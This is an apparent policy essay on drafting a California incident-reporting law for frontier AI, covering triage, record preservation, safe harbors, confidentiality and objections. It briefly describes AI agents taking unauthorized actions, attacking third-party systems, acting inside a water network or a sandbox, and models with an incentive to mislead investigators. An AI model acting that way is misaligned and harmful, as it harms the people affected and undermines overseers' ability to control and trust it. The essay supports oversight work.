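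A drafter can copy the list of records to preserve from the federal practices, which call for developers to keep model weights, intermediate versions of the model, network logs and the actions that controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. National Law Review warns that this may conflict with privacy rules and with companies' own schedules for deleting data, so the statute should state which prevails.

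The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency for such inquiries, partly because transportation investigation boards' findings on root causes have led to better safety rules. Under California's November report, Cal OES would investigate after each emergency shutdown it orders, according to UA.News. That rule would miss an event like the July attack if the agents stopped before officials heard about them. An injury or one of the most serious 72-hour reports should be enough to start an inquiry, even without a shutdown.

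### Sorting the reports

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues advise California to decide early how to triage information about incidents, which they say is one of the design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, so triage can't replace a better threshold. Michael Chen, a member of their writing group, has since moved to Cal OES.

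Suppose three reports arrive on the same morning. The first describes an agent that is still active in a water network, the second a theft of model weights last week, and the third an agent that an alarm stopped inside a developer's sandbox. The duty officer should first ask which danger is continuing, and call the water utility. The officer should then ask whether anyone else needs a warning, and so deal with the stolen weights before the sandbox incident. An engineer can read the sandbox report later and record which safeguards failed and which one worked.

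This order differs from a ranking by harm. A fatal accident that ended yesterday deserves a thorough investigation, but the investigation can wait an hour while officials deal with an agent that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

No single office is likely to understand every report. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be best placed to receive information in their own fields. They look for four qualities in any government recipient: secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to respond. Since developers need one place to report, Cal OES could receive every report and forward the specialist ones to the relevant agencies.

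A standard form would save a lot of work. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. The form should have fixed fields for the model's access, its actions and the safeguard that stopped it, and space for a narrative.

An office with a large monthly log will be tempted to use an AI model to read it. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by trial and error have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize this. The federal practices recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family. At a minimum, the office shouldn't use a developer's own model to sort reports about that model.

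### Safe harbors and accountability

Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next incident. In the week of the November recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks, according to CalMatters.

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbors that would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. The broadest version, full immunity for any event a company reports, would bring in the most reports. But a reckless developer could then escape liability for an accident by reporting it, leaving the people its model had hurt to bear the losses.

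A narrower protection would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying facts open to investigators. Bonta could still have used OpenAI's logs and its engineers' testimony. His work would have been slower but still possible, as long as the law also required OpenAI to preserve the logs. The narrower protection seems better for near misses, where the state mainly wants to learn and there is usually no injured person waiting for compensation.

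A developer should lose the protection if its report was late without good reason, left out important facts, or described a failure it had already promised to fix. Events that a developer hid should get no protection. The case for any safe harbor is weaker for injuries, because they are hard to conceal anyway.

GovAI's suggested pilot is sensible because nobody knows how much protection AI developers need before they become candid. An office could offer protection for two years and have auditors check whether developers were reporting a larger share of what they found. A rise in the number of reports wouldn't be enough evidence that developers had become more candid, since models might be misbehaving more often.

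Kolt and colleagues describe two other incentives. The first is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive information about risks and fixes from the others. The second is a deposit that developers pay before joining and get back in stages if they take part in good faith. Both are more useful in a voluntary system, because a company that must report anyway has less to gain from joining. But even when reporting is mandatory, reciprocity could reward developers whose reports are detailed enough for others to learn from.

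### Confidentiality and public knowledge

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The exemption protects trade secrets and working methods of attack, but it also prevents voters from judging whether the office acted on a warning. The Institute for Law & AI says it is unclear what consequences the reports will have.

A drafter can provide for a report to be shared in part, rather than published or hidden in full. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an essay on a web forum, proposes dividing the information by who needs it. The public would learn whether the developer had suspended access to the model, why there was an investigation, who was conducting it and when to expect the next update. Officials and independent evaluators would see much more. Only people working on a fix, or checking it, would see details that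 could help someone repeat the attack. Officials would have to cite a specific risk to justify keeping information secret, and review that decision later.

Other developers also need to know, since their models may have the same weakness. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about incidents and near misses with participating developers and independent experts, but giving commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models only to government. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise emphasizes getting timely, actionable information to the right people.

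Under the three-tier clause, the office could publish a short notice of every 24-hour and 72-hour report within 30 days, naming the developer, unless an official recorded a specific reason to wait. Naming developers will make some less candid, but these events have usually affected an outsider who can talk to the press anyway. The log could stay confidential, apart from yearly totals for each kind of event, because it contains the failures that only the developer knows about and so depends most on the developer's willingness to write them down.

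### Objections from industry

Developers would object that the clause asks for too much. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that safety rules should focus on the highest-consequence risks. A monthly list of every significant unauthorized action goes well beyond that. A company whose agents carry out billions of actions could spend more time deciding what is "significant" than fixing what went wrong.

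The objection is fair for the log. The office could let developers report a thousand similar events as one line with a count, and drop categories that prove useless. The objection is weaker for the first two tiers. A model that is still out of control, or that has broken into a third party's systems, is close enough to the highest-consequence risks that the office should hear about it.

Companies would also say that 24 hours is too short to know anything, and that engineers should spend those hours stopping the model. The penalty is a better reason for concern than the deadline, because a first report can be a phone call, but a court will later decide what a tired engineer should have believed. The law could excuse a late report if the developer wrote down at the time a reasonable judgment that no report was required.

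### Objections from safety advocates

Advocates would object that the developer still decides what happened. ARI complains that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and the three-tier clause has the same problem. Its wider wording doesn't help if nobody checks the logs, so an outside auditor would have to search a sample of them independently. The state would have to choose or license auditors so that they didn't depend on the developer for future contracts. California's November report recommends licensing auditors and suggests that officials could assign them to companies.

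The clause also applies only once a model has done something, so a developer need not report tests showing that a model can design a new pathogen if it does so only when the testers ask. This is a serious gap, but a separate duty to report dangerous capabilities would fill it better than a longer list of incidents, because a capability has no victim, no date and no safeguard that stopped it.

Some advocates would go further, arguing that reporting alone can't stop an incident. The November report proposes letting officials order a company to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The 24-hour tier would give them some of that evidence in time to act. Without this power, an official who received an urgent report could do little more than ask the developer to stop.

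The hardest objection to answer concerns models that the clause doesn't cover. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power can't account for agents, and that autonomy, tools and the place of use are better measures of risk. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If those models fall below the computing threshold, their developers would have no duty to report, however much harm the worm caused. Extending the monthly log to everyone who runs such a model would give the office more reports than it could handle. Extending only the 24-hour tier to them might be manageable, but the office would first have to make sure that thousands of small companies knew the duty existed.
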